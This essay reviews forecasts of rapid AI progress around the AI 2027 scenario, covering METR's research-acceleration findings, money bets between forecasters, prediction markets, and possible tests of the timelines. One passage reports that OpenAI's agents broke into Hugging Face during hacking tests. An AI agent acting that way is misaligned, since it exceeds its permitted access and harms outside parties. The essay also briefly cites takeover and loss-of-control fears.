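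Others gave timelines at least as short as the authors'. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. According to thezvi, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

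Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. She compared METR's findings with the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress runs twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company had told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that it already had. A separate paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

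Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, if each two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again, then starting at four times the old rate, the next two years' worth takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. The total stays under twelve months however many steps follow.

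Whether the pace keeps doubling is a separate question from whether AI has sped up research so far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. In his account of the feedback loop, better AI supplies more research labor, that labor has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI. After METR's findings, he considers the first link much stronger than he had thought.

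He changed his mind much less about whether more labor will keep producing more research. The pace of progress has already roughly doubled without a shortage of chips for experiments, which rules out the view that such shortages block any large speed-up. A shortage could still appear later, when AI does far more of the work, and Davidson had always found that possibility more plausible. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so researchers would have to wait for more computing power to find them. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and was not confident.

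Ten days after the update, Naam published his comparison of benchmarks with real work, mostly at OpenAI and Google. The comparison bears on how the authors use METR's estimate for Anthropic, though it doesn't contradict the estimate itself. Progress on an index of well-specified tasks can double in pace while agents remain unreliable at the vaguer work a superhuman AI researcher would have to do.

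## Bets and forecasts that are still to be settled

In their latest forecast, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That prediction has a deadline, as do many of their critics' predictions. Soon after publishing *AI 2027*, they invited skeptics to bet money against them, and in their post on reactions to it they confirmed two bets out of many offers.

### The bets against the authors

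Diego Basch, a software entrepreneur, bet the authors $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, will judge. The bet favors the authors only if the milestone has more than a 50% chance of arriving in time. Lifland's median was 2030, so by his own forecast it was a poor bet for the authors, and it looked no better when they moved their dates later during 2025. The AI Futures Project moved the dates earlier again in April 2026, and if the November forecast is right, the authors should win with about a year to spare.

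Rauch may find the bet hard to judge. Only the company running the agents can measure whether they are numerous and fast enough to meet the milestone's definition, and it may keep its best system private.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that by April 2028 the scenario would not have proved as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kulveit pays $800 if it has, and the authors pay $100 if it has not, so they break even at a probability of

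100 / (100 + 800) ≈ 11%.

The team member who wrote the post called these odds "criminal" and thought the team was giving Kulveit money. On the published terms, that means putting the team's chance of winning below one in nine. The judges will be chosen from Zvi Mowshowitz (who writes the blog thezvi), the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AIs at the time.

A probability of one in nine now looks too low. The AI Futures Project estimated in July 2026 that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. If that continues, in April 2028 the world will be where the scenario had it in July 2027, nine months behind. The 2021 essay missed its dates for chip export limits and the game Diplomacy by more than that. However, the judges could reasonably care more about one big miss than several small ones, and the scenario has superintelligence arriving in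 December 2027.

### Why an intelligence explosion is hard to price

The authors complained that most of the other offers came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten such bets amount to one large bet, because the authors would win or lose them all together. They asked instead for conditional bets about what would happen if an explosion came.

People who disagree about whether AI will cause explosive growth also disagree about what money would be worth afterwards, since the winner of a bet might be dead or so rich that the prize hardly matters. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the largest bet of this kind, which five people agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, would grow by at least 15% within a year at some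 point before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them. The five measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count, and they count only humans in the population.

The odds imply a probability of 60 / 300, or 20%, if a dollar is worth the same to the winner either way. If it is worth less after explosive growth, the believers need to be more confident before the bet is worth taking:

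| Value of a dollar after explosive growth, relative to a dollar without it | Lowest probability at which 4:1 odds are worth taking |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| A tenth | 71% |

The same effect makes it easier for Moll and Ho to offer long odds, since they would pay out only in a world where the money mattered less. So the 20% could be well below what either side believes. The parties adjust the stakes for consumer prices, which protects the winner against inflation but not against catastrophe or abundance. No money is in escrow, so a winner in 2033 has to trust the loser to pay. Skeptics could avoid many of these problems by paying at the start and having the believers repay a larger sum if nothing has happened by the deadline.

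*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet made in May 2025 by two users of the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Marcus pays $25,000 if there is a crash by the end of 2026 and receives $5,000 otherwise, which implies a 17% chance of a crash. A crash requires two of three conditions: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter with less than $8.5 billion in data-center sales at Nvidia.

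Remmelt has almost certainly lost, since the two AI companies' combined annualized revenue was about $60 billion in the spring. But Gary Marcus worries about profits and the return on investment, and investors could lose most of their money without revenue falling anywhere near these levels.

### Marcus's bet with Brundage

Marcus and Brundage agreed their bet in December 2024, before AI 2027 came out. It concerns ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027:

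- Four that ordinary adults might manage: following a new film, following a new novel, writing accurate obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two for experts: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Four at the limit of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making Nobel-level discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

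If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage donates $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task nobody has attempted if success would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Brundage and Marcus both promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities for the $22,000. If the winner kept the money, Brundage would need to be 91% confident to accept these odds. The two also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they attributed to Brundage's confidence.

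Marcus is more likely to win the bet, because even if AI can do all six easier tasks, Brundage needs at least two of the four hardest. The proofs are his best prospect among those, although a later proposed amendment would require the AI to succeed on all 20 test papers. Of the easier tasks, learning video games seems within reach given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though commercial games are far more complicated.

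A win for Marcus would be only weak evidence against AI 2027's forecasts, because a company could have a superhuman coder at the end of 2027 that writes mediocre screenplays. The bet's code task is the closest to the superhuman coder milestone, but the bet could end without anyone learning how much that task affected the result.

### What comes due at the end of 2026

LEAP asked its panelists in spring 2026 for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, and when a model would reach eight hours. The medians the Forecasting Research Institute published do not fit together well:

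| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year of eight hours | Implied doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 93 months |

The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that time horizons double about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. Progress would then have to slow to less than a fifth of that pace for their eight-hour date to be right. Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the public's forecast by May, and METR's October data listed no model with a longer time horizon. Under the doubling times Kokotajlo and Lifland adopted in April, the best models should have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

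If METR's next time-horizon estimates for the strongest models exceed eight hours, the forecast by LEAP's experts would be off by about four years. If the estimates are still near three hours, that would suggest that AI 2027's doubling times were too short.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described her January forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The highest value in METR's October data was 17.4 hours, so her original range may still prove right.

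Both forecasts may be hard to settle. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November, which could change a model's measured horizon, and people would then argue about which version of the test a forecast refers to.

Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025) closes on December 31. In February 2026, with 60 traders, it gave these probabilities:

| Prediction | Probability | State of play |
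|---|---|---|
| The leading AI company earns $45 billion in 2026 | 70% | Plausible, but depends on full-year accounts |
| The mainstream view of AI shifts from hype to the next big thing | 65% | A matter of judgment |
| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | 48% | Requires a consensus that AI can fully replace a junior engineer |
| A public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 | 28% | Past its deadline, with little public data |
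| China nationalizes AI research | 9% | No sign of it |

In a March copy of the Manifold market, the question about the 10²⁷ FLOP model still stood at 28%, although its deadline had passed at the end of 2025. The market's creator had avoided questions that nobody could check, such as whether OpenAI had a secret Agent-1, but this one was nearly as hard to check because companies rarely publish how much computing power they used.

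### What comes due at the end of 2027

Lunt published a long list of predictions for the end of 2027, partly so that he could gloat that Christmas if they came true. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his confidence, but many of the predictions are clear enough to check:

| Lunt's prediction | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
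| People broadly agree that language models are plateauing | Wrong so far |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Doubtful, at least inside AI companies |
| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | Disputed |
| AI can beat many video games it has not played before | On course |
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or coders | Holds |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Holds |

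METR reported in August that the break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. OpenAI says that its safety work grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up after the incident. Agents breaking into a real company goes beyond the "hype-driven scariness" that Lunt had allowed for.

Lunt also thought that AI made him less than 25% more productive and that people who claimed bigger gains were basically mistaken. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. That shows the company thinks the agents are worth a great deal, but it doesn't measure how much they increase output.

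METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence against Lunt's claim about self-improvement. But METR warned, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, so the two analyses partly conflict.

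Lunt's prediction that AI will not outperform most researchers is the one that Lifland and colleagues now directly contradict. It was holding up well in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee. Lifland and colleagues expect this to change within about a year.

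Metaculus's questions on general AI are also open, but their answers would do little to settle the dispute over AI 2027's timelines. A system could pass the easier question's tests in September 2027, as the crowd forecasts, without changing Marcus's mind. The harder question requires robotics, so the first system to meet its criteria could arrive late even if AI automates research on AI 2027's schedule.

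### Outcomes that would separate the two sides

A high time horizon at the end of 2026 would count against LEAP's medians but not against Marcus, who has already granted that models are improving on tasks a computer can check. An AI market crash would not settle the argument either, because the AI 2027 authors gave such shocks as a reason for later dates, and Marcus could be right about the finances but wrong about the technology. The revenue and game-playing predictions are consistent with both accounts.

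The arrival of a superhuman coder or researcher is a much better test, though an arrival would be stronger evidence than a failure to arrive. Suppose AI 2027 gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a skeptic gives it 5%. If it arrives, the odds move towards AI 2027 by a factor of 12. If it does not, they move towards the skeptic by only 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. A failure to arrive would be stronger evidence after another year. With invented chances of 85% and 10% by the end of 2028, it would favor the skeptic by a factor of six.

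Records of real work could change minds sooner. Agents' success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose to 35% in October, multiplying the odds of success by about 3.6 in seven months. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the success rate would reach about 66% in May 2027 and 87% in December. A rate still below half at the end of 2027 would be strong evidence against the authors' current dates, unless researchers had started to give agents much harder tasks. Rapid progress alone would not refute Marcus, since agents could still fail at choosing what to research. He would have more trouble explaining agents that could design evaluations METR's staff found useful, which no model managed in November.

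A deliberate pause in AI development would invalidate most of these tests, since AI 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown. The published terms of Basch's bet contain no exception for a pause, so he would presumably still collect his $100.
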